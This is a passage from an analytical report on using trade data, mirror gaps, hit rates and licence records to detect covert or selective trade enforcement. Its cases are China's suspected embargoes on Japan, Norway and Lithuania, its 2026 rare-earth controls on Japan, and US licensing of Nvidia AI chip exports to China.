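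### Other explanations for the same numbers

Exports to the disfavoured partner could have fallen because a cloud company there cancelled a large data centre. The triple difference cannot correct for a change in one country's demand for AI servers, whether from a cancellation like this or from a boom like Malaysia's. The partner's government may also have discouraged purchases, as China did with the H20. Or exporters may have stopped selling there because they feared penalties, even if officials have treated everyone the same.

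Buyers may also move orders from the disfavoured partner to the favoured one. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because the test counts each moved order twice, as a loss for one country and a gain for the other. Suppose $20 million of the favoured partner's $300 million would otherwise have gone to the disfavoured partner. Without that shift, the disfavoured partner would have $100 million and the favoured partner $280 million, and the shortfall would drop from 37.5% to about 16%.

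A larger mirror gap can mean that officials are deliberately ignoring smuggling, but it can also mean that smugglers have become better at hiding it. If enforcement is stricter in the disfavoured partner, smugglers may move to the favoured one and widen its gap, even if officials there work as hard as before. Deliberately ignoring smuggling can also shrink the gap, because a chip dealer who knows that nobody will act on an export declaration can fill it in truthfully, whereas a Tunisian importer had to lie to customs to save tax, however friendly the inspector was.

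The number of seizures is just as ambiguous, because it combines three things:

seizures = shipments × share inspected × share of inspections that find a violation

Seizure totals alone cannot distinguish biased enforcement from a difference in smuggling. Suppose each partner receives 1,000 shipments, and officers seize ten of the disfavoured partner's and two of the favoured partner's. They may have inspected 10% of the disfavoured partner's shipments and 2% of the favoured partner's, and found violations in 10% of inspections in both cases, which would suggest bias. Or they may have inspected 5% of each partner's shipments and found violations in 20% of the disfavoured partner's inspections and 4% of the favoured partner's, which would suggest that the disfavoured partner has more smugglers.

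More data could separate these explanations:

| Data | What they could show | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications and denials, by type of chip and buyer | Fewer applications suggest weaker demand; more denials of similar applications suggest stricter treatment | Companies that expect a refusal may not apply |
| Share of shipments inspected, among those with similar risk scores | Whether officers check one partner's goods more often | The risk scores may themselves reflect earlier bias |
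| Violations found per inspection (the hit rate) | Whether extra inspections are finding extra violations | The partners' shipments may differ in risk |
| Penalties for confirmed violations | Whether officials punish similar offences alike | One partner's offences may be more serious |

Risk scores can hide selective enforcement because they often depend on past seizures. If officers inspected only the disfavoured partner's goods for years, only its traders will have a record of violations. A scoring system based on that record will then give those traders higher scores, and officers who inspect them more will appear to be following the evidence.

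### Why hit rates can mislead

Researchers who study bias in police searches often compare hit rates, and the same reasoning applies to customs. An officer who only wants to catch violators should inspect the riskiest shipments. Suppose 5% of inspections of the disfavoured partner's goods find a violation, compared with 20% for the favoured partner's. The officer could apparently catch more smugglers by shifting inspections from the disfavoured partner's shipments to the favoured partner's. Not doing so looks like bias against the disfavoured partner.

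The trouble is that the officer's decision depends on the least risky shipment that still seems worth inspecting, while the hit rate is an average over all inspections. The two can be very different if one partner has more high-risk shipments. These figures are also invented:

| | When officers inspect | Shipments inspected | Violations found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even treatment** | | | | |
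| Disfavoured partner | Risk of 20% or more | 100 at 20% risk | 20 | 20% |
| Favoured partner | Risk of 20% or more | 50 at 20% risk, 50 at 60% | 40 | 40% |
| **Biased treatment** | | | | |
| Disfavoured partner | Risk of 20% or more | 50 at 20% risk, 50 at 60% | 40 | 40% |
| Favoured partner | Risk of 40% or more | 100 at 40% risk | 40 | 40% |

If officers treat both partners evenly, one partner's hit rate is twice the other's, and the officers seem to be harassing the disfavoured partner. If they are biased, the hit rates are equal, even though officers would let through a shipment from the favoured partner with a 30% risk and open one from the disfavoured partner with a 20% risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

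One approach is to compare only shipments that officers barely decided to inspect, but this requires knowing how they judged each shipment's risk. Inspecting a random sample of shipments from each partner is simpler, because it estimates how common violations are. The sample has to be large, though. If 1% of shipments contain a violation, 200 random inspections will find two on average, so finding one violation from one partner and three from the other could easily be chance.

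Performance measures were similarly misleading in Madagascar's customs. The inspectors most involved in the corruption looked like some of the best in the port because they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. Chalendard and colleagues found that these inspectors had obtained a larger share of the most valuable declarations. About half of the suspicious declarations had a high potential tax yield, compared with a quarter of the others. Among high-yield declarations alone, the inspectors with more suspicious pairings collected less.

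Hit rates also depend on what inspectors choose to record. In Madagascar, they recorded less fraud in the suspicious declarations, even though those were riskier. A low hit rate can therefore mean either that inspectors are searching harmless shipments from a country they distrust, or that they are finding violations by traders they favour and not reporting them.

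## Suspected hidden embargoes tested against trade data

Foreign officials and companies have several times accused China of cutting off trade over a political dispute and denying it. If they are right, Chinese officials discriminated covertly, using customs checks or licences to punish one country while hiding the reason. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions, argues that vague measures give Beijing plausible deniability. It finds that Beijing announces sanctions only when it can plausibly invoke the WTO's national security exception, as it did over American arms sales to Taiwan.

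Hidden embargoes have no published rule to cite, so accusers have to rely on trade data and what companies tell them. Researchers have tested such accusations for Japan and Norway, and the European Union used Chinese customs figures in a WTO case over Lithuania.

### Rare earths for Japan in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later the New York Times reported that China was restricting exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Ifri's *Spat in the East China Sea Offers Lesson on Raw Material Dependence* (2010), unnamed industry officials said the goods could not be loaded at Chinese ports. China denied the reports, and Japanese officials at first played them down because shipping delays were common.

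Accounts differ on how long the stoppage lasted. Hitachi, Sony and other Japanese companies had gone three weeks without a shipment by mid-October, according to a New York Times report summarised in Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010). Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010) puts the end in early November. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, gives nearly two months, and Knowledge at Wharton gives more than two. King and Armstrong (2013) note that the ban has become a common example of China using economic leverage, but they ask whether it happened in their title, *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*

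Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, tested the story with Japanese customs data for August to December 2010. Four ports handle the vast majority of Japan's rare earth imports, and Japanese customs sorts them into six categories, so there are 24 series to follow each month. If Beijing had ordered an embargo, imports in every category should have dropped sharply at every port. Instead, some of them rose:

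| Change in imports | Share of series that rose | Approximate number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| August to September | 46% | 11 |
| September to October | 17% | 4 |
| October to November | 41% | 10 |

When trade in a product fell at one port, it also fell at another port only about a third of the time. Johnston concludes that if China's leaders did order an embargo, it was "a very ragged one", and that the claim of an embargo needs much more evidence than the press gave.

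The September figures are a weak test because the embargo reportedly began on 21 September and the voyage takes three to five days, so arrivals would have stopped around the 25th and the month would have lost only about a fifth of its imports. October is a better test, and the fall that month was broader than the word "ragged" suggests. If each series were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, four or fewer would rise in only about one month in 1,300. The series are not independent, and some may have had no trade in either month, but something probably reduced Japan's imports in October.

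China's export quota may explain the drop in shipments. The quota for 2010 was just over 30,000 tons, 40% less than in 2009, and Ifri wrote in September that exporters were using it up quickly. That would have left them less to ship in the autumn, even without the dispute over the trawler captain. Johnston also points out that shipments had fallen more steeply in earlier months, when Japanese demand ran up against the quota, and nobody had suspected an embargo then.

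Johnston's test uses only Japanese imports, so it cannot distinguish an embargo on Japan from a shortage of quota, which should affect all buyers. Knowledge at Wharton reports that shipments to the United States and the EU resumed within 10 days, long before those to Japan. American and European import statistics for the same months could confirm this earlier resumption, which would be stronger evidence of discrimination than any pattern among Japanese ports.

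A real embargo could also barely show in monthly data if it was short. Suppose Japan normally imports 100 tonnes a month and Chinese ports stop loading for two weeks from 21 September. With four days at sea, nothing arrives from 25 September to 8 October. September's imports fall to 80 tonnes. October loses another 26 tonnes, but if the whole 46-tonne backlog arrives by the end of the month, October's total is 120. Importers could smooth the figures further by clearing stock already in bonded warehouses in Japan.

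A complete stoppage lasting into November is much harder to hide, because October's imports would have been close to zero in all 24 series. Johnston's data are inconsistent with that, unless the rare earths took another route. Johnston says exporters may have smuggled them out through a third country. Japanese customs should still have recorded such goods as Chinese by origin, so recorded imports from China could have continued during a real embargo on direct shipments.

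Import data also can't show who stopped the shipments, and the stoppage would be a government embargo only if China's leaders ordered it. They may have, since its reported start coincided with Premier Wen Jiabao's toughest demands for the captain's release. Some of Johnston's sources suggested that customs officials had slowed approvals on their own initiative, which Johnston thinks would be unusual for a Chinese bureaucracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Chinese officials said the industry had acted spontaneously out of anti-Japanese feeling.

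Japan never got a WTO ruling on whether China had singled it out in 2010. As Physics Today explains, it is hard to bring a case over an embargo that nobody has acknowledged or documented. Japan, the United States and the EU did file complaints in 2012, but those concerned China's published export restrictions. *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015) describes the American victory in that dispute and adds that Chinese companies had been evading the quotas.

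### Norwegian salmon by way of Vietnam

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Chinese border officials then put Norwegian salmon through longer quarantine and stricter veterinary checks, and importers could not get licences for larger quantities. *Too big to fault?* (Kolstad 2016) notes that open sanctions would have conflicted with WTO rules.

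Norway's total exports to China nevertheless rose by more than 50% between 2010 and 2014, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott*. Sverdrup-Thygeson concludes that trade did not suffer the severe impact many had predicted. Kolstad objects that exports had been growing by almost 20% a year before the prize. At that rate they would have more than doubled in four years, so a 50% increase could still hide a large loss.

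Past growth might not have continued either, so Kolstad uses a method called synthetic control. It combines other countries into a weighted average that resembles Norway before the dispute, and treats that average's later exports as what Norway would have sold. For fish, the synthetic Norway is about 40% Iceland, 35% the United States, 14% Chile and 11% Canada. Norway's direct exports to China fell short of it by:

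| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 6% | 22% | 10% |
| All goods | 3% | 22% | 16% |

By 2014 the shortfall had largely disappeared. Iceland may have gained some of the sales that Norway lost, which would make the synthetic Norway look too successful and the loss too large. Kolstad allows for this with a worst case in which the country with the largest weight, w, picks up Norway's entire loss, x. The measured shortfall T then counts part of the loss twice:

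T = x + w × x

x = T / (1 + w)

For fish, T is $176 million over the three years and w is about 0.4, so the loss would be at least 176 / 1.4, or about $125 million.

To see whether chance could explain the result, Kolstad repeated the calculation for each of 35 other countries as if China had sanctioned them. In 2012 Norway had the second-largest shortfall of the 36, and a rank at least that high would occur by chance about 5.6% of the time (2 / 36). Only Japan, which was in a territorial dispute with China, had a larger shortfall. Norway did not stand out in 2011 or 2013, so the dollar estimate includes two years in which the shortfall could easily be noise.

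All these figures cover only direct exports. Kolstad cites earlier work by Chen and Garcia suggesting that traders sent some goods through Hong Kong and Vietnam instead. Garcia and Nguyen (2023), in *Market Integration through Smuggling*, found a break in monthly salmon trade data from 1997 to 2018. It came in March 2011, five months after the prize. From then on, but not before, a fall in China's imports of Norwegian salmon in one month predicted a rise in Vietnam's imports in a later month. Garcia and Nguyen infer that smugglers were supplying the Chinese market from Vietnam.

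Direct trade figures alone therefore overstated Norway's loss. *Effects of Insulting a Nation*, a master's thesis at BI Norwegian Business School, estimates that up to $560 million of Norwegian salmon was re-exported, along with $70 million of halibut. If even a quarter of that salmon reached China between 2011 and 2013, that quarter was worth $140 million, which is within Kolstad's range for the entire loss of direct fish sales.

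The rerouting through Vietnam makes the loss smaller, but it also strengthens the evidence for a hidden embargo. If Chinese demand for salmon or Norwegian supply had fallen, direct sales would have fallen too, but traders would have had no reason to send more through Vietnam. The rerouting suggests that demand in China continued and that something at the border was blocking direct shipments.

Chinese inspectors could also have blocked the salmon out of genuine concern about fish disease. Ruling that out would require knowing whether they treated salmon from other countries with similar health records the same way. Trade data can show whether those countries' sales fell, but not how the inspectors made their decisions.

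### Lithuania's 80% drop and the case that lapsed

In November 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name instead of the usual "Taipei". In early December Lithuanian exporters reported that their country had disappeared from China's electronic customs system, so nobody could file a declaration for their goods. China denied that it was coercing Lithuania.

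The European Union, which handles trade policy for its members, began a WTO case against China, DS610, in January 2022. When the EU requested a panel that December, the European Commission cited Chinese customs statistics showing that Lithuania's exports to China had fallen by 80% in the first ten months of 2022 from a year earlier. Because the figures were China's own, it was harder for China to dispute the size of the drop.

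Lithuania sells little to China, so losing a few contracts could noticeably reduce its exports there, but would be unlikely to cut them by 80% across many industries. Latvia and Estonia would be good placebo comparisons because they are small neighbours with similar routes to China. If their exports to China held up, neither weak Chinese demand nor Baltic shipping problems could explain the fall in Lithuania's.

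The Commission based its accusation on specific actions by China, not on the trade totals. It said it had evidence that Chinese customs refused to clear Lithuanian goods, and that the authorities rejected import applications and pressed companies elsewhere in the EU to remove Lithuanian parts from products they sold to China.

These practices would affect trade statistics differently. If Chinese customs turns away a container that has already left Lithuania, Lithuania records an export but China records no import, which creates a negative mirror gap. If the exporter cannot file a declaration in China and never ships the goods, both countries record less trade and no gap appears. Pressure on a German manufacturer would reduce Lithuania's sales of parts to Germany, but it would not show in trade between Lithuania and China because the finished machine would still reach China as a German product.

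No panel ruled on this evidence. The EU suspended the case in January 2024, citing technical reasons, and did not revive it within the 12 months allowed by WTO rules, so the panel's authority lapsed in January 2025. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that the pressure did not stop Lithuania from hosting the Taiwanese office.

### China's open restrictions on Japan in 2026

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, set off a new dispute with China in November 2025 by suggesting that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could bring a Japanese military response. On 6 January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which include some rare earths. Because China announced these restrictions instead of hiding them, they show what trade data look like when a government is known to be restricting exports to one country.

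The drop is specific to Japan. China's exports of seven controlled rare earths fell 51% to Japan and 16% worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Sputnik's *中国对日稀土出口上半年骤降51%，镝铽出口量归零* (2026), a Russian state media report based on Nikkei's figures. Japan therefore received about 42% less than if its trade had followed the world total (0.49 / 0.84 ≈ 0.58). The difference from other buyers is larger, because the world total includes Japan. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* reports that rare earth magnet exports in July fell 52.2% to Japan and 3.6% worldwide, a relative shortfall of about 50%.

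China's magnet exports to all countries were 77% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, and those to South Korea had nearly tripled, according to Sputnik's *日媒：中国对日稀土磁体出口持续低迷，6月仅128吨* (2026). These increases look more dramatic than they should because June 2025 was probably an unusually low starting point. China had restricted rare earth exports that April, during its tariff dispute with the United States.

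The restrictions affected some minerals much more than others. Chinese customs data showed that exports of dysprosium, terbium and molybdenum powder to Japan had been at zero since January, while those of germanium and graphite had not changed significantly, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, a Kyodo report from July. Gallium shipments resumed after a four-month pause, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026). By August, magnet exports were down only 17.1% from a year earlier, but those of unwrought tungsten were still down 94.7%, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

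This unevenness weakens one part of Johnston's test. A restriction ordered from the top need not reduce trade in every product at once if officials decide case by case. Sputnik's sources say that China still licenses some exports to keep Japanese companies from leaving its supply chains altogether, and that it approves the most sensitive magnets only when a factory might otherwise have to stop. Johnston's comparison of the same product at different ports is more reliable, although a licence for one company could still raise imports at the port it uses.

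The exporter's and importer's records disagree even when a restriction has been announced. Chinese customs recorded no dysprosium exports to Japan in the first half of the year. Japanese figures list no dysprosium from China in January, February, May and June, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), which implies that some arrived in March or April. Those shipments may have come through a third country, as Chinese antimony apparently did to reach American buyers, or have been in a Japanese warehouse since 2025. The two customs offices may also define the product differently.

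A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in October that the controls aim to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The fall in shipments of magnets, which go into electric cars and home appliances, suggests that the restrictions reach well beyond military goods. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* describes the restrictions as explicitly tied to foreign-policy signalling. It is harder to establish whether licensing officials are deliberately refusing civilian buyers, because their decisions are not public.

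### What it took to attribute intent

| Case | Size of the drop | Timing | Specific to one country? | Evidence beyond trade data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Broad in October, but imports continued | Within weeks, as the quota was running out | Unclear | Companies' reports of blocked shipments, which China denied |
| Norway, 2010 | Fish exports 22% below the estimate for 2012 | Break five months after the prize | Probably, given the detour through Vietnam | Longer quarantine and refused licences |
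| Lithuania, 2021–22 | 80% in ten months | Within weeks | Probably, but best checked against its neighbours | Goods refused at customs, import applications rejected |
| Japan, 2026 | 51% in six months, for controlled rare earths | From the month of the announcement | Yes | China's own announcement and stated aim |

The size of the drop mattered mostly because it limited the innocent explanations. Ordinary swings in trade could produce a 22% shortfall in one year but are very unlikely to produce one of 80%. For Japan in 2010, the size of the drop would have been weak evidence of an embargo, because the quota could also have cut shipments sharply. A triple difference that compared rare earths with similar unrestricted goods, and Japan with other buyers, would have been more useful than a finer breakdown of Japan's imports.

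To show that a drop in trade was due to discrimination, the accusers needed evidence of what officials had done. A rejected customs declaration identifies an authority, a date and a shipment, and the rejection can be compared with the treatment of similar goods from another country. Lithuania's exporters had this kind of evidence, while the reports about Japan in 2010 relied heavily on unnamed people in the industry. Even a rejected declaration does not show the motive, which the accusers in all three covert cases inferred from the political quarrel just before.

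That inference is risky because people remember the quarrels that were followed by a fall in trade and forget the others. Johnston similarly complains that commentary on Chinese foreign policy tends to consider only confirming examples. Counting every quarrel of the same kind avoids the problem. Kolstad cites a study by Fuchs and Klann which found that countries whose political leaders met the Dalai Lama exported on average 16.9% less to China in the year of the meeting and the year after, with no effect later. Lost contracts and bad harvests should average out over many such meetings, so the pattern is good evidence that China punishes countries for them. It cannot show that China punished any particular country, since a country's exports often change by that much for other reasons.

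## Is the enforcement of AI chip controls selective?

Several governments can affect whether an AI chip reaches a buyer in China. The United States grants or refuses the export licence, China can block the chip at its border, and Malaysia or Singapore may stop it on the way. Any of them could quietly treat similar countries or firms differently, and a fall in shipments looks much the same whichever government caused it.

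### Less from American chipmakers, more from foreign toolmakers

Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission, studied how the American controls changed exports to China from the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Of their 32 product codes, 13 cover chips and related parts, 17 cover equipment that chip factories use, and two cover wafers and the chemicals for making them. None covers servers or the boards that carry AI chips, so the study leaves out most AI hardware.

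The paper by Bonnet and colleagues looks at four waves of controls. The June 2020 wave covered chips for military use, and the August 2022 wave covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. The October 2022 and November 2023 waves covered advanced chips more broadly, along with the equipment for making them. The paper leaves out restrictions on named Chinese companies such as Huawei, although these are an obvious way to treat one firm differently from another.

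The regression is a triple difference, with other products and other destinations as the comparison groups:

exports = exp (β × (after the control) × (China) × (targeted product) + fixed effects) × error

The method does not take the logarithm of exports, so it can keep months in which a country exported nothing. A β of 0.508 means a rise of e^0.508 − 1, or 66%.

That is the estimate for equipment exports from countries other than the United States, and it amounts to about $11.45 billion a year. American exports of targeted chips fell by 21.6%. This second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from a fall of 39% to no change. The results by exporter are below, with brackets around those that are not significant even at the 10% level:

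| Exporter | Equipment sent to China | Chips sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | (+19%) | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | (−8%) |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | (+24%) | (+17%) |
| Malaysia | (+11%) | (+1%) |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

Some of the increase in equipment exports probably has nothing to do with the controls. After years of state investment, China was opening new chip factories in 2023 that needed equipment. Bonnet and colleagues could not fully remove Chinese demand for each product in each month, because that would also have removed the effect of the controls. When they allowed for demand at the level of broader product groups, the 66% increase shrank to 37%. American equipment exports may also have grown. If they grew by 19%, the other countries gained only about 40% relative to American suppliers (1.66 / 1.19 = 1.40).

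### Leniency, gaps in the law or substitution?

These results cannot show whether the United States is lenient towards its allies. Leniency would mean that US officials knowingly ignored European or Japanese sales that broke US rules while punishing similar sales by others, and the study has no data on violations.

Much of the increase could have been lawful. US rules cover a foreign-made machine only if it depends enough on American technology, and they restrict only some models. Bonnet and colleagues cite reports that Chinese customers who could not buy the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML ordered more of the models it could still export.

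Chinese companies also had reason to stockpile. Japan began restricting equipment exports in July 2023 and the Netherlands that September, according to Hayakawa. Third countries' equipment exports rose by 28% after the October 2022 wave and by 74% after the November 2023 wave. Bonnet and colleagues think that fear of further allied restrictions sped up the purchases.

Substitution through gaps in the law is therefore the most likely explanation, though leniency in particular cases remains possible. The differences among allies are also uncertain. The EU's increase is about twice Japan's, but the two estimates are only 1.9 standard errors apart if their errors are independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

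A mechanical test for selective enforcement could wrongly suggest that Washington was far stricter with Taiwan than with Singapore. Relative to the comparison goods, Taiwan's chip exports to China changed by a factor of 0.74 and Singapore's by 1.37, a ratio of 0.54. But Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, largely for American designers, while Singapore is a trading hub with large assembly plants. A rule that restricts only advanced chips should therefore reduce Taiwan's exports more, even if officials apply it evenly. Bonnet and colleagues also mention Taiwan's political alignment with the United States, which could make its companies more cautious than the law requires.

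An earlier study ranks the countries differently. Using data up to September 2023, Hayakawa found no significant change in exports to China of Taiwan's main type of chip or of Japanese equipment, but significant falls in Korean memory chips and Dutch equipment. The two studies use different product codes and statistical methods, and Hayakawa's data end before the November 2023 wave, which had the largest effect on equipment. The rankings differ too much between the studies to safely infer which ally Washington favours.

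Some unequal treatment is written into the rules. Hayakawa notes that US officials consider applications to supply chip factories in China case by case if the owner is headquartered in the United States or certain other developed countries. The November 2026 rule likewise requires a licence for exports to Malaysia but exempts buyers with an American parent. Whether these distinctions match the real risk of diversion is a separate question from whether officials apply them evenly.

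Older research suggests that politics may affect who gets American technology. Hayakawa cites a 2008 study by Fuhrmann that found democracies received more dual-use goods from the United States. But democracies might ask for more of these goods or pose less risk, so this does not show that officials treated similar license applications differently.

### Rerouting through Southeast Asia

If officials ignored diversion through friendly countries, exports to those countries might grow after each control. Bonnet and colleagues tested this for the ten members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. American exports of targeted chips and equipment to the region did not change significantly. Other countries' equipment exports to the region rose by 21% or 36%, depending on whether the sample included China, but their chip exports did not change significantly.

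Rerouting to China could explain the increase in equipment shipped to Southeast Asia, but so could new factories in Malaysia or Vietnam. Bonnet and colleagues warn that the result does not prove violations, because they did not examine shipments from Southeast Asia to China.

The lack of any increase is weak evidence about AI chips, because none of the 32 codes covers servers. The test would have found no increase even if dealers had smuggled every Nvidia server sent to Malaysia into China.

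### Which Chinese companies got H200 licences

Licence records are a much better source on how officials treat individual firms, but until recently the public could not see them. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal authority to release some. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

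The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent's total is twice Alibaba's, which would suggest favouritism only if the two had asked for similar numbers on similar terms. The other 2.5 million chips were not necessarily refused, since some applications may have been pending or withdrawn.

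All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr also reports that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. A test of whether BIS was lenient with listed companies therefore needs to use the list as of the date of each decision.

Journalists have questioned how carefully officials checked the buyers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of a New York Times investigation, reports that approved Chinese companies had empty offices. One was New Matrix, based in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), which summarizes the investigation, reports that New Matrix's owners had links to a private equity fund on the Commerce Department's own trade blacklist. Tom's Hardware's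 *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two such companies. The committee claims that Nvidia also asked to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

If the reports are right, they are evidence of poor vetting, but they would be evidence of favouritism only if BIS had refused other buyers with equally doubtful addresses and owners.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. He may have been carrying out announced policy, since President Trump had said that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. It would be selective treatment if officials left similar applications from Nvidia's competitors waiting.

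Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). His statement addresses the worry that China was getting too many chips, but it doesn't show whether some applicants got faster decisions. Nvidia argued for the sales on commercial and strategic grounds. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

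### What licensed H200s do to the trade figures

Licensed H200s leave a clearer trace in trade data than most AI chips. Technopolis News reports that they went through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. American customs should therefore have a record of their arrival and departure.

The detour also creates misleading mirror gaps. Suppose $1 billion worth of H200s goes from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then to China. Taiwan records an export to the United States, and the United States records an export to China. If testing does not change the origin, China records an import of Taiwanese goods:

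| | Exporter's record | China's record | Gap (M − X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to China | $1 billion | $0 | −$1 billion |
| Taiwan to China | $0 | $1 billion | +$1 billion |

The positive gap with Taiwan looks like smuggling, although every chip had a licence and every declaration was truthful.

These trade figures cannot show whether officials favoured Tencent over Alibaba, because both companies' imports are recorded as Chinese imports. They could show that BIS favoured Nvidia over AMD only if the two companies' chips were recorded under different product codes or shipped from different countries.

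### Private letters, delays and prosecutions

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private letter, without publishing a rule. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. The public found out because Nvidia told its investors. China's WTO complaint objects to the use of these private letters.

Bonnet and colleagues count the August 2022 requirement as a general control because it covered all Chinese buyers, even though it applied to one supplier's chips. They find that it had no significant effect on other countries' chip exports to China. The requirement would have been selective if BIS had left a competitor free to sell equally powerful chips. Judging that would require knowing what letters the competitors received and how powerful their chips were.

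A letter to a smaller company could go unnoticed in monthly chip trade data. If the company accounts for 10% of exports under a code and the letter halves its sales, the total falls by 5%, or by less if competitors take over some of the orders.

Licence delays are even harder to see. If BIS makes one exporter wait 30 days and a similar one 120 days, the second exporter's sales appear three months later under the same code. If both ship everything by December, the annual total is the same as it would be under equal treatment. The second exporter could also lose its customer because of the wait, and the total might still be the same because the first exporter makes the sale instead.

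Trade data do not record prosecutions, although dealers may change their routes after an arrest. A claim of special access has been made about prosecutions too. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that, after Singapore detained a former Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce Department officials to ask what was going on. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

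This sequence does not show that Nvidia received favourable treatment, and prosecutors have since subpoenaed the company. Finding out whether prosecutors spare large companies would require comparing the cases they brought with similar ones they dropped.

| What US officials might do | Trace in trade data | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one Chinese buyer and refuse a similar one | None in national totals | Applications and decisions, by buyer |
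| Restrict one supplier by letter | A fall, if the supplier dominates its product code | The letters and the suppliers' sales |
| Make one exporter wait longer | Later shipments, or none if a competitor takes the order | Dates of applications and decisions |
| Prosecute some dealers and spare others | At most a change of route | Case files, including dropped cases |

### How China's own restrictions confuse the picture

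The Chinese government can also cause chip shipments to China to fall. In 2025, Chinese officials pressed companies not to buy the H20, without publishing an order. In October of that year, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had begun stricter checks for Nvidia chips at major ports.

Beijing later also restricted the H200. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Beijing was approving imports case by case by August 2026, starting with deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

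Far fewer H200s have reached China than the US has approved for sale there. In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers was growing while deliveries remained negligible. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by early November.

| Stage | Chips | Share of the number requested |
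|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million | 100% |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | 26% |
| Entered mainland China by early November (H200s only) | About 40,000 | 1% |

Some 840,000 chips had American approval but had not arrived. An analyst who saw only the first and last rows might wrongly conclude that the United States had blocked 99% of the chips.

The number shipped depends on whichever limit is lowest:

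chips shipped = min (US licences, Chinese permissions, chips Nvidia will sell)

Suppose the United States licenses 100,000 chips, China lets in 10,000, and Nvidia is willing to sell any number. If US officials then cut the licenses to 50,000, shipments stay at 10,000, and the stricter policy does not show up in trade data. If China instead lets in only 2,000, shipments fall by 80% with no change in US enforcement.

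In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. She did not explain why it had stopped, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had filed its new rule the day before her statement. If shipments stay at zero, a comparison of trade before and after the rule cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of Nvidia's decision or Chinese policy.

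Mills, again citing the New York Times, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Nvidia's sales figure also casts doubt on this claim, because at an assumed $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the company's licensed sales for the quarter. Kessler had also said in July that very few had been shipped before then. The 600,000 may be chips that BIS had approved but Nvidia had not yet delivered.

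Comparing chip deliveries to mainland China with deliveries to Chinese companies' data centres abroad can separate the effects of American and Chinese policy. Chips for the data centres abroad may need an American licence, but they don't need Chinese import approval. If those deliveries continue while deliveries to the mainland stall, American licensing is unlikely to be the cause of the stall. The comparison requires delivery records by company, because trade data don't show whether a server imported into Malaysia is for ByteDance or another company.

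Chinese customs checks could also shrink mirror gaps even if smuggling doesn't fall, because a buyer who fears that officers will seize a smuggled H100 has a reason to hide it too.

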